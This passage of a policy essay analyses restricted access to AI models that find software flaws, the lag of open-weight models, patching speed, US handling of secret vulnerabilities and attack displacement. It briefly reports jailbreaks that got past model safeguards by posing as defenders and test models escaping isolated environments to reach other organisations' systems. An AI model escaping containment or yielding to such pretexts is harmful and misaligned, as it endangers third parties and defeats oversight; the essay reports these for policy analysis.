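Restricting Mythos accomplishes little if criminals can download a model as good. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open-weight models matter more to criminals, who can run them without a company watching and use them across many parts of their business, from breaking in to extending their access.

In July 2026, the top American models appeared to be comfortably ahead of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at exploiting software flaws. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. *China's Kimi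 K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The difference was starker for the worst outcome, an exploit that lets an attacker run any code. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model a month earlier, had averaged 11. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The comparison with the American models has two weaknesses. The institutes had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so members of the public would not have got the same results from them. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall ability is also less certain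 than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone.

Scores like these show that open-weight models are behind, but not how long attackers must wait. Comparing these models with older closed ones helps estimate that delay. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. CAISI (2026) independently made the same match. On longer simulated attacks, AISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI put the overall delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released over most of 2025. It treated the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it had far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

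The open-weight models were also cheaper. An attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. With another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, it cost $1.19, although that model was less capable.

AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight developers would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, but they soon did. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and considered the result dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks in August. During that time only selected security partners could use the model, as in a brief version of Glasswing. By late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues,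 2026) said that the models the company had worried about in April "have now arrived".

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GLM-5.3 was still behind the best closed models, by six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

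AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI judged that the gap had broadly held since July, even as openly available models became more capable.

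Attackers have therefore had to wait about four to seven months for each step, somewhat less than the eight months Ee and Kraprayoon estimated and near the short end of the 6 to 12 months Anthropic expected in June. The gap has also shrunk since 2025, which is evidence against the kind of entrenchment where leaders pull steadily further ahead. Attackers without the newest model are at a real disadvantage, but restricting a given level of ability loses most of its purpose after about half a year.

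Some attackers don't need to wait for access to a restricted model. A state's intelligence service may steal one, train its own, or use skilled staff to find flaws, as such services did long before AI. Restriction is mostly aimed at criminals and smaller states. It might still slow a large state, since the group in the 2025 campaign chose a commercial American model even though it had other options.

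### Whether the restriction holds

Attackers can get round a restriction by using an insider's account or by stealing the model itself. Reports of unauthorised access to restricted models make the first danger hard to dismiss, and it should grow with the number of organisations given access. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one of *n* organisations does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is roughly 40% for 50 organisations, about the size of Glasswing at its start, and 87% for 200. The 1% is invented, but the chance rises with the number of organisations whatever fixed figure is used.

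The argument for restriction conflicts with itself, because giving more insiders access can protect more people but also makes a leak more likely. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need advanced tools, which is hard to reconcile with tightly restricting who can prompt the model.

However, a stolen account does much less damage than a stolen model. The developer still runs the model on its own machines, keeps records of what users ask, and can close the account when it notices something odd, so the thief gets some days or weeks of use. A thief who copied the weights would have the model for good and could share it, so one such theft could end a restriction that can survive several stolen accounts.

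Restricting access also does not prevent accidents inside the companies that build the models. Developers have disclosed cases where models being tested got out of supposedly isolated environments and reached other organisations' systems. Woodward and Rogoyski object to news stories that described such models as having gone rogue, because the companies had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the tests. They argue that a substantial share of the near-term risk comes from how companies deploy and contain models, and that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release. Keeping a dangerous model private prevents misuse by strangers, but the company can still cause harm through carelessness, and few outsiders could notice.

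### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Restriction is more than a delay mostly because of the work insiders do in the meantime. Anthropic reported that by June the roughly 50 initial partners in Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The partners were scanning their own code, much of which other organisations run, so repairs would protect people with no access to Mythos. In the announcement, Anthropic did not say how many of the flaws the partners had patched, so the total is a better measure of the work still to do than of any gain in safety.

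Some of the repairs were certainly made. Companies usually publish a vulnerability once they have a fix, so the rise in published flaws that Epoch AI found in April and May probably reflects a rise in fixes too. But Anthropic said that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the new bottleneck, and that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to getting repairs written and installed.

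Repairs lag behind discovery. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model at once and collect suspected flaws by the next morning. Somebody then has to confirm that each flaw is real, tell the program's maintainers privately, and wait for a fix that does not break anything else. The maintainers of free software are often volunteers with other jobs. After they release the fix, the owner of every affected machine has to install it, and a hospital may not be able to update a scanner until its manufacturer approves the change. Models can help with much of the early work, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, but models help much less with getting those patches installed.

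Publishing a fix also gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw before users update, as the Firefox experiment showed. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to turn a published fix into an attack, so even weekly updates to Firefox and Chrome may be too slow. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to send them to users. Otherwise, a programme that finds thousands of flaws and repairs them slowly could give attackers thousands of hints, especially now that attackers have open-weight models that can read them.

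A simple model helps to show how long a lead would have to be. Suppose that defenders start with a stock of known flaws and patch half of those remaining every *h* months. After *h* months half are left, after 2*h* months a quarter, and after *T* months the share left is 2^(−T/h). If *T* is the lead time, the share patched before attackers catch up is:

share patched in time = 1 − 2^(−T/h)

With a six-month lead, defenders who halve the number of unpatched flaws every three months will patch 75% of them before the lead runs out, while defenders who take twelve months to halve it will patch only about 29%.

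| Lead time (*T*) | Half patched every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| 6 months | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| 12 months | 94% | 75% | 50% |

The share patched in time depends only on the ratio of *T* to *h*, so halving the time it takes to patch helps as much as doubling the lead. This favours spending on repairs, because competitors determine the lead and a developer can do little to lengthen it. A lead of five months, roughly the gap between Mythos 5 and the open weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, would let the fast defenders patch 69% in time and the slow ones 25%. Patching 90% in time would take a lead of about 3.3 times *h*, or ten months for the fast defenders and forty months for the slow ones. Even ten months is longer than any recent gap.

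The model overstates the benefit of restriction in some ways. It assumes that defenders patch at a steady pace, but people usually fix the easy cases first and may never reach old machines that nobody maintains. It counts all flaws equally, although an attacker may need only one. It also leaves out the new flaws that each generation of software adds. In other ways, the model understates the benefit. Defenders can repair the most dangerous flaws first, and they can check new code with the AI before releasing it, as some Glasswing partners do. A flaw that they patch a month after attackers catch up also does less damage than one they never patch.

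Even so, some organizations patch much more slowly than the average. A large company with its own security team may halve its unpatched vulnerabilities in weeks, while a small clinic running the same software takes a year. The insiders' lead then protects some outsiders well and others hardly at all. Glasswing seems to have given defenders a useful head start, but nobody can say how useful until someone publishes how quickly its partners' fixes reached users.

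### Milder safeguards and the three levels of access

A developer worried about misuse can release a model to the public with strict safeguards instead of limiting it to selected users. In April, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, urged Anthropic to release Mythos Preview to everyone, with safeguards that err toward refusing too much. He argued that companies learn much more about a model once the public is using it, and that keeping models for internal use is itself risky. Anthropic took a similar approach with Fable 5 two months later.

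The case for restriction depends heavily on how well such safeguards stand up to determined attackers. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers got past a public model's safeguards by pretending to be defenders. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. In their tests, the same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was comparing its own products with a competitor's, and a patient attacker would try more than simple techniques. Still, the results suggest that safeguards have improved enough for public access to most functions, though they also block some honest security work.

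Safeguards on open-weight models are a weaker alternative, since users can remove them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot instead removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights. But AISI found the model's performance comparable to that of Mythos 5, which suggests that removing the data made limited difference. This may be because the model's hacking skills, like those of Mythos Preview, came mostly from general coding ability, which a developer can hardly remove from a model meant for programmers.

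Nobody can recall published weights, which is a strong reason to be cautious about publishing them. The case is weaker for keeping the public from using a model that runs on the developer's own servers. If that release goes badly, the developer can tighten the safeguards or take the model down, though some attackers will already have used it.

The 2025 proposal for differential access treats all this as a matter of degree. It sets out three levels, and developers choose between them according to how dangerous the capability is, how much other people depend on a given defender, and how safely that defender can handle the tool:

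- **Promote access** is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes the tool widely available, perhaps even as an open-weight model, and actively encourages defenders to adopt it through subsidies or early access.
- **Manage access** is for capabilities of medium risk. The developer checks who users are, controls which functions they get and monitors what they do, while giving priority to defenders whose work protects others.
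- **Deny by default** is for the highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would give a user the offensive power of a state. Only a few defenders get access, after rigorous vetting. In its most extreme form, nobody but the developer and governments has any.

Defenders should have an advantage at all three levels, including the strictest. One suggestion is for a government or developer to keep a powerful model to itself and use it to run realistic test attacks for other organisations, which would learn where they are weak without being able to prompt the model. The proposal also warns that withholding tools from defenders is dangerous, because attackers may get similar ones elsewhere.

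*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls Glasswing a differential access programme. At first, Glasswing came close to denying access by default. OpenAI's credits for essential services promote access, while Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue fall between the two.

The proposal recommends wider access to a capability once openly available models can match it, so the appropriate level of restriction falls over time. Mythos Preview's exploit-writing was a reasonable candidate for deny by default in April, when no open-weight model came close to it. By December, anyone with suitable hardware could run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Refusing comparable help to an identified tester now inconveniences the tester more than it hinders a capable criminal, although it may still stop amateurs who cannot run a large model themselves. The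 case for limiting access to a small group is much stronger for abilities that only the newest models have. It is strongest in the first few months, provided that those with access use the time to get fixes to everyone else.

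## Early knowledge of software flaws as a source of power

The case for restricting a flaw-finding model depends on the people who have it helping to get flaws repaired, but governments sometimes have a reason not to. Whoever finds a flaw first can report it so that the software's maker can patch it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's machines. Doing both rarely works for long, because a patch that protects a country's own hospitals also protects the foreign ministry its spies want to break into.

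Private researchers who find a flaw also choose whether to take it to the software's maker or sell it to another buyer, such as a government. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note in *Taking Stock* that buyers with malicious aims will almost always pay more for a flaw than the maker will.

An advanced model gives an agency many more flaws to either disclose or keep secret. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) cites an estimate by Columbia University researchers that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, held 50 to 250 secret flaws in a given year. The partners in Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. An agency that found as many and kept one in a hundred would have 100 new secret flaws, which matches some estimates of the NSA's whole stock. The US government may also get to search first, since an executive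 order of June 2026 invites developers to give it new models up to 30 days before their other partners.

### "Nobody but us"

Under a rule of thumb that intelligence officials call "nobody but us", an agency may keep a flaw secret if its rivals are unlikely to find it or to be able to use it. In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that takes acres of supercomputers to exploit. He argued that if only the NSA has the computers, it has no duty to fix the weakness. Exclusive access to the best flaw-finding model would give an agency a similar advantage.

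The agencies have a serious case for keeping some flaws secret. Foreign officials, arms smugglers and terrorists use the same phones and programs as everyone else, so an agency that disclosed every flaw in common software would lose much of its ability to read their messages. Rival services would not disclose theirs in return. Disclosure can also expose past operations, because a target that learns of the flaw can search its old records for signs that someone used it. If nobody else was going to find the flaw, reporting it protects hardly anyone.

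The argument depends on that last claim, and an agency can only guess whether it is true. If the guess is wrong, the harm falls mostly on hospitals, companies and individuals who run the software and had no part in the decision.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

In the United States, a board of officials uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which software flaws to keep secret. "Equities" means the agencies' competing interests. The government created the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014, when officials revealed it while denying that they had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a program that encrypts web traffic. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, agencies did not follow the process for its first three years. The NSA was the only agency that reviewed the flaws it found,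 and it did so internally.

The board includes the CIA, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description and a recommendation to the board's secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and they have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. If they cannot agree, the board votes. After a vote to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. If the board votes to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the flaw again every year, or within one business day if officials learn that criminals or another state are using it.

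A revised charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw. The board weighs how dangerous the flaw would be in other hands against how useful it is for intelligence, policing or military operations. It also considers how relations with industry and other countries would suffer if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. The process sometimes leads agencies to disclose valuable flaws. For example, the NSA publicly reported a critical flaw in Windows 10 that attackers could have used to read encrypted web traffic and pass off malware as genuine Microsoft code (Loomis and Scott, *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains*, 2021).

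Flaws skip the review if an agency buys them under a non-disclosure agreement or gets them from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. Agencies must still tell the board how many flaws they have excluded. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in Dark Reading to the exception for purchased flaws because non-disclosure agreements are reportedly very common. A seller needs such an agreement to sell the same flaw to several customers.

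The board also has options between full disclosure and full secrecy, such as telling only selected organisations about a flaw. This would let the government protect its own networks and those of favoured companies while everyone else, including rivals, stayed exposed.

The government has long said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws the board reviews. The only annual count it is known to have published is for the 2023 fiscal year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosed flaws. The board had reviewed 29 of them for the first time and had decided in earlier years to keep the other ten secret. The intelligence agencies do not collect data on how many of the 39 the software makers then patched.

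The page gives no figure for flaws kept. If the 90% claim held for new cases that year, the board kept at most three, which would be very few for a country with such a large hacking programme. Either the agencies need fewer secret flaws than outsiders suppose, the claim is out of date, or the agencies obtain many flaws through the exceptions, and nobody outside government can tell which.

The board's judgement is also hard to check. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to estimate the danger of a flaw, because it cannot see who has built its code into medical devices or cash machines. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained that the public does not know how often the agencies that attack outvote those that defend. Only the duty to report to Congress is set in law, and a president can change the rest of the process. Jason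 Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist now at Columbia, thought the Trump administration could easily reverse the default, so that agencies would keep flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them. The process falls well short of public control by Pettit's standard, because people cannot challenge decisions they never hear about.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue is the standard example of a leaked exploit for a flaw that an agency had kept secret. The NSA's exploit targeted the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and it let an intruder run code on a machine without any action by the user. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that it had lost control of the tool, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow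 Brokers published the exploit that April.

A month later, attackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread by itself to other machines. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. In June, another program that used EternalBlue, NotPetya, caused billions of dollars in damage.

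The patch had been available for two months when WannaCry struck, so slow patching was partly to blame. But if the NSA had told Microsoft when it found the flaw, machine owners would have had years to install the patch instead of weeks. The Washington Times (2017) linked the publication of the revised charter that November to concern over such losses. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said at the time that the government must guard the flaws it keeps as carefully as the armed forces guard their weapons (SiliconANGLE, 2017).

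Secret software flaws are hard to guard, partly because using a flaw can reveal it. In 2019, the security company Symantec found that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA tools a year before the Shadow Brokers published the NSA tools they had obtained. The Chinese group had probably copied the tools from an attack it observed. An agency that assumes "nobody but us" can exploit a flaw may therefore be wrong even if no rival could find the flaw independently.

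### How often two parties find the same flaw

The doctrine is mainly about rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the same flaw. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often this happens, and their results differ by a factor of two or more.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute with historic ties to the US military, had rare access to about 200 zero-days collected between 2002 and 2016. The zero-days came from a company that sold them to governments and other customers, and Ablon and Bogart checked which had since become public. CyberScoop reported that others had discovered 0.87% of a given stock of flaws after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before someone disclosed them or the software's maker accidentally removed them while changing the code.

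Herr and colleagues used public and company records to study more than 2,600 reported flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained the Heartbleed flaw. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity flaws. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In OpenSSL, only 2 of 57 flaws were rediscovered.

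These are corrected figures. The first version of the study, which Naked Security covered, gave a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and Schneier then learned that many of the duplicate reports for Chrome came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting twice, so they checked the duplicates by hand and removed those reports. They also withdrew a claim about how many of the NSA's flaws others would find, because outsiders don't know what kinds of flaws the agencies keep.

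Differences in which flaws the studies examined probably explain much of the gap between their results. A company that sells to governments has reason to collect flaws that are hard to find and likely to last. People who report flaws for rewards often search the same popular programs with the same tools, so they should find the same flaws more often.

Both methods also miss some rediscoveries. RAND could count only finds that became public, so its figures would omit a foreign intelligence service that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that RAND's measure doesn't quite address what worries the critics. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only between the first report and the public announcement, after which nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. Over 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the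 first report. The rates Herr and colleagues found are therefore only loosely comparable with RAND's yearly rate, and might have been higher if the flaws had stayed secret for longer.

In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an executive at Exodus, which sells exploits, also disagreed with RAND, saying that the average zero-day lasted closer to one year, and three at most. The Shadow Brokers' leak provides a small test on flaws the NSA held. Someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws, or 20%, though Herr and colleagues warn against reading much into so few cases. RAND's sample probably better matches what an intelligence agency keeps, but both studies describe a time when finding such flaws took scarce human skill.

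### How long a secret lasts

Suppose that other people find a share *p* of an agency's secret flaws each year. The share that only the agency knows after *t* years is then:

share still exclusive = (1 − p)^t

A rate of 0.06 is close to RAND's figure, and 0.20 is close to the rate for Android. If models were widespread and five rivals had similar ones, each with an independent 20% chance per year of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one would find it within a year would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67.

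| Yearly rediscovery (*p*) | Exclusive after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 88% | 73% | 54% | 11 years |
| 0.20 | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 3 years |
| 0.67 | 33% | 11% | under 1% | almost none | 7 to 8 months |

The formula is only approximate. At 5.7% a year, it predicts that others will have found 56% of the flaws after 14 years, but in RAND's data the figure was 40%. The flaws that survive the early years are probably the hardest to find, so the formula overestimates how many old flaws others have found. The formula also leaves out theft, which is how most people first heard of EternalBlue.

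Even at the low rate of 0.06, an agency with 100 secret flaws should expect rivals to find about six in the first year, and it will usually not know which six. At a rate of 0.67, rivals would find about 67. Each of these flaws also leaves the country's own citizens who use the software open to attack.

### When models spread and when they don't

The rate of rediscovery should rise as good models spread. Others are already using AI to look for flaws. The Atlantic Council reported in May 2026 that Google had identified the first zero-day that hackers found and exploited with AI, and Aspen Digital noted that a researcher had used the open-weight model Kimi K3 to find new flaws. Models that work in similar ways may also find the same flaws, in which case a single rival could rediscover far more than 20% of them a year.

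Widely available models therefore make hoarding flaws less useful. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best ones, a flaw that only the newest model can find might stay secret for about half a year before it becomes much easier for others to discover. The board's yearly review would be far too slow for such flaws. At the highest rate in the table, rivals would know of roughly two thirds of them before the next review. *After the Flood* (Healey and Michael Daniel, 2026) argues that the United States must change how it keeps flaws because AI will find so many more of them. War Room (2026) notes that earlier critics had called for agencies to keep flaws for less time and reassess them more often.

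If only one government has an advanced model for finding software flaws, it can find many more of them while its rivals find them no faster than before. Each flaw it keeps secret therefore retains its value, and its stock of them grows. The government can also use the model to protect its own systems against those flaws. The more effectively a restriction keeps the model from rivals, the more reason a government with access has to hoard the flaws it finds.

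Such a government would also lose by letting the model spread, because others would find the flaws it keeps secret sooner. Officials who help decide who gets access would therefore have a reason to keep the group small that they could not discuss in public, and this could entrench the government's position. There is no direct evidence that any official has acted on this motive, but outsiders would find it very hard to detect.

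As AI models spread, flaws stay secret for less time, but how much less depends on how many flaws there are. If software contains an enormous number, even good models will often find different ones, so rediscovery will stay fairly rare. An agency would then lose little by reporting a flaw, since it could find another, perhaps by the next morning, though it might argue that reporting one barely helps because attackers could find another too. Reporting flaws in bulk, as the Glasswing partners did, also protects people in a way that reporting them one at a time does not. The agencies' case for secrecy is strongest when a flaw is hard to replace and rivals lack the means to find it. Cheap, widespread models make both conditions less common.

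### Telling the state first

A government can learn of software flaws from other people's reports. Under Chinese regulations that took effect in September 2021, a company that supplies software or network equipment in China must report a flaw in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The regulations also generally bar anyone from publishing the details before a patch is ready, or giving them to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The ministry shares the reports with other state bodies. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced some of this sharing to organisations tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

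The rule gives the Chinese state early knowledge of flaws in products also used in the rest of the world. The state can work on an exploit while the maker is still writing the patch, then use it against anyone slow to install the patch. A company that reports late risks punishment. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. An engineer there had found a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and the company had reported it to the program's maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

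The American counterpart is voluntary and sets no deadline for companies that choose to report flaws. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm flaws, coordinate patches, and keep participants from scanning the same software twice.

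The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on July 14 and said it had already begun to take in flaws and rank them by priority. Little else is known about how it operates. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that it mainly coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to make them. At the launch, officials had not specified which agency would run it day to day, how they would protect its data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. The law firm McDonald Hopkins noted in *Gold Eagle Initiative* (2026) that it was not open to the public.

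In August, experts told Geller (2026) that the government's promises about its vulnerability clearinghouse were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). Staffing is one reason for doubt. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and argues that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. The NSA has largely escaped such cuts and may be the agency best equipped to run the programme, but it also has the most to gain from keeping flaws secret.

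How long the US government can use early knowledge of a flaw depends on how it learned of the flaw. A company that reports a flaw in its own product will normally patch it, so the government has at most until users install the patch. A flaw that the clearinghouse finds with its own scans could stay secret for years. The equities process should cover those flaws, since it applies to flaws that agencies and their contractors discover, but the order does not mention that process. It is less clear whether the process covers flaws that companies hand over voluntarily.

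Both systems also show the state what others have already found, which it needs to know to judge whether a flaw is known to "nobody but us". An agency with access to the clearinghouse's records could check whether industry had scanned a program and missed a particular flaw. If so, the agency could keep the flaw secret with more confidence. The records would also be valuable to a thief because they would list serious unpatched flaws.

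## Small organisations and rival firms outside the circle

When an organisation with access to the AI reports a software flaw, the fix can also protect people who have never heard of the access programmes. If an agency keeps the flaw secret, everyone who runs the software stays exposed. Organisations without access do not always benefit when those with it become safer, because attackers who can no longer break into a bank may target a dental practice instead.

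### Spillover and displacement

Spillover is protection that reaches people who did nothing to create it, as when a dentist installs a patch for a flaw that a bank found with a restricted model. Displacement occurs when attackers move from protected targets to less protected ones.

Suppose a thousand organisations suffer 100 successful attacks a year, spread evenly, so each has a 10% chance of being hit. One hundred of them, which used to suffer 10 of the attacks, then get a restricted model and become immune. If the attackers give up on those 10, the 900 outsiders still suffer 90, and their rate stays at 10%. If the attackers redirect all 10, the outsiders suffer 100, and their rate rises to 11.1%. The outsiders would then be safer than before only if the insiders' shared patches cut successful attacks by more than a tenth.

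### What car thieves did about Lojack

Economists have measured both effects in car theft. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car, which the police switch on remotely after the owner reports a theft. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the police recovered 95% of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall. Thieves can't tell from the outside whether a car has Lojack, so they are just as likely to steal it as the car beside it. Any fall in thefts therefore benefits every car owner in the area.

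Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, tested whether thefts fell. Lojack needs local police to cooperate, so it reached American cities one at a time, starting in Massachusetts in 1986. According to university lecture slides on the study, titled *Lojack*, the data cover 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and include local economic conditions, policing and age distribution.

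In central cities, every three Lojacks prevented about one car theft a year. After Lojack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles. Crime was changing quickly in those years, so these declines alone are weak evidence that Lojack worked. But other kinds of crime did not change appreciably where Lojack was available, which suggests that the device was responsible rather than a general improvement in policing.

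Only about 2% of cars had a Lojack transmitter five years after the product entered a market. Even that small share could matter because professional thieves handle many cars. If 3% of cars have a transmitter, a workshop that dismantles 50 stolen cars a year has a 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, chance of receiving at least one. With 100 cars, the chance is 95%. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack led to the break-up of 53 such workshops.

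Ayres and Levitt estimated that one more Lojack car tracker in a high-crime area gave society benefits worth fifteen times its cost. The owner or their insurer received less than 10% of the total benefit, so people buying for themselves would buy far too few.

Lojack had a different effect in Mexico, where thieves knew which cars had it. From 2001, Ford installed it in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised this. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts to compare each group of cars before and after the device was introduced. The risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48%, which prevented about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by about 22 a year, so roughly 18% of the prevented thefts moved there. He found no clear evidence that thieves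 turned to other models.

In his earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that most of the prevented thefts reappeared in neighbouring states. Because his estimate changed so much, there is reason to treat any single figure for displacement with caution.

Patching resembles the Mexican scheme more than the American one, because attackers can often see who has patched. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, note that existing tools can scan the internet's roughly four billion IPv4 addresses for a given program in minutes. An AI system could then probe each machine running that program for signs of an outdated version.

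Detecting intruders can work like Lojack, the hidden car tracker. If a few clinics in every hundred had monitoring that attackers could not see, a gang that attacked 50 clinics would probably trigger it in at least one. A security firm could then block the gang's tools for all its customers, and everyone else could do the same if the firm published what it had learned. A developer that wants to help outsiders therefore has some reason to favour defenders who share what they detect.

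The table applies different amounts of displacement to the thousand organisations. It also includes a case where insiders used to suffer 40 of the 100 attacks, which may be more realistic because Anthropic chose organisations that many people depend on. "Cut needed" is how much shared patches must reduce successful attacks to leave outsiders no worse off than before.

| Attacks on insiders that move to outsiders | Outsiders' rate if insiders had suffered 10 | Cut needed | Outsiders' rate if insiders had suffered 40 | Cut needed |
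|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | none | 6.7% | none |
| 18% | 10.2% | 2% | 7.5% | 11% |
| Half | 10.6% | 5% | 8.9% | 25% |
| All | 11.1% | 10% | 11.1% | 40% |

If displacement is at the level seen in Mexico, even modest spillover leaves outsiders better off. Displacement is probably higher for ransom gangs, because they can take a ransom from anyone, whereas Mexican car thieves seem to have wanted parts for particular models. It is probably lower for spies, because a service that wants a foreign ministry's files has no reason to attack a dental practice instead.

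Admitting more organisations to the circle could make things worse for those who remain outside. If 100 attacks are spread evenly across 1,000 organisations, the attack rate is 10%. If half the organisations then become immune and attackers redirect all 100 attacks to the other 500, the rate for those 500 doubles to 20%. Shared patches would have to prevent half the attacks to bring it back to 10%.

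All these figures assume that attackers can carry out only a limited number of attacks. Murphy and Stone argue that this has been true until now because skilled attackers were much scarcer than vulnerable companies. If AI removes the shortage, a gang no longer has to choose between the bank and the dentist. Protecting the bank would then redirect few attacks, but only because the dentist would be attacked anyway. The growth in attacks would be a much greater danger to outsiders than displacement. If attacks on the 900 doubled from 90 to 180, the attack rate would rise from 10% to 20% even without displacement.

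### Whose effort decides security

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three ways in which the security of a group can depend on the efforts of its members, and illustrates them with a city's defensive walls:

- **Total effort.** The sum of everyone's work matters, as when many builders strengthen one wall. Reviewing a very large program is similar.
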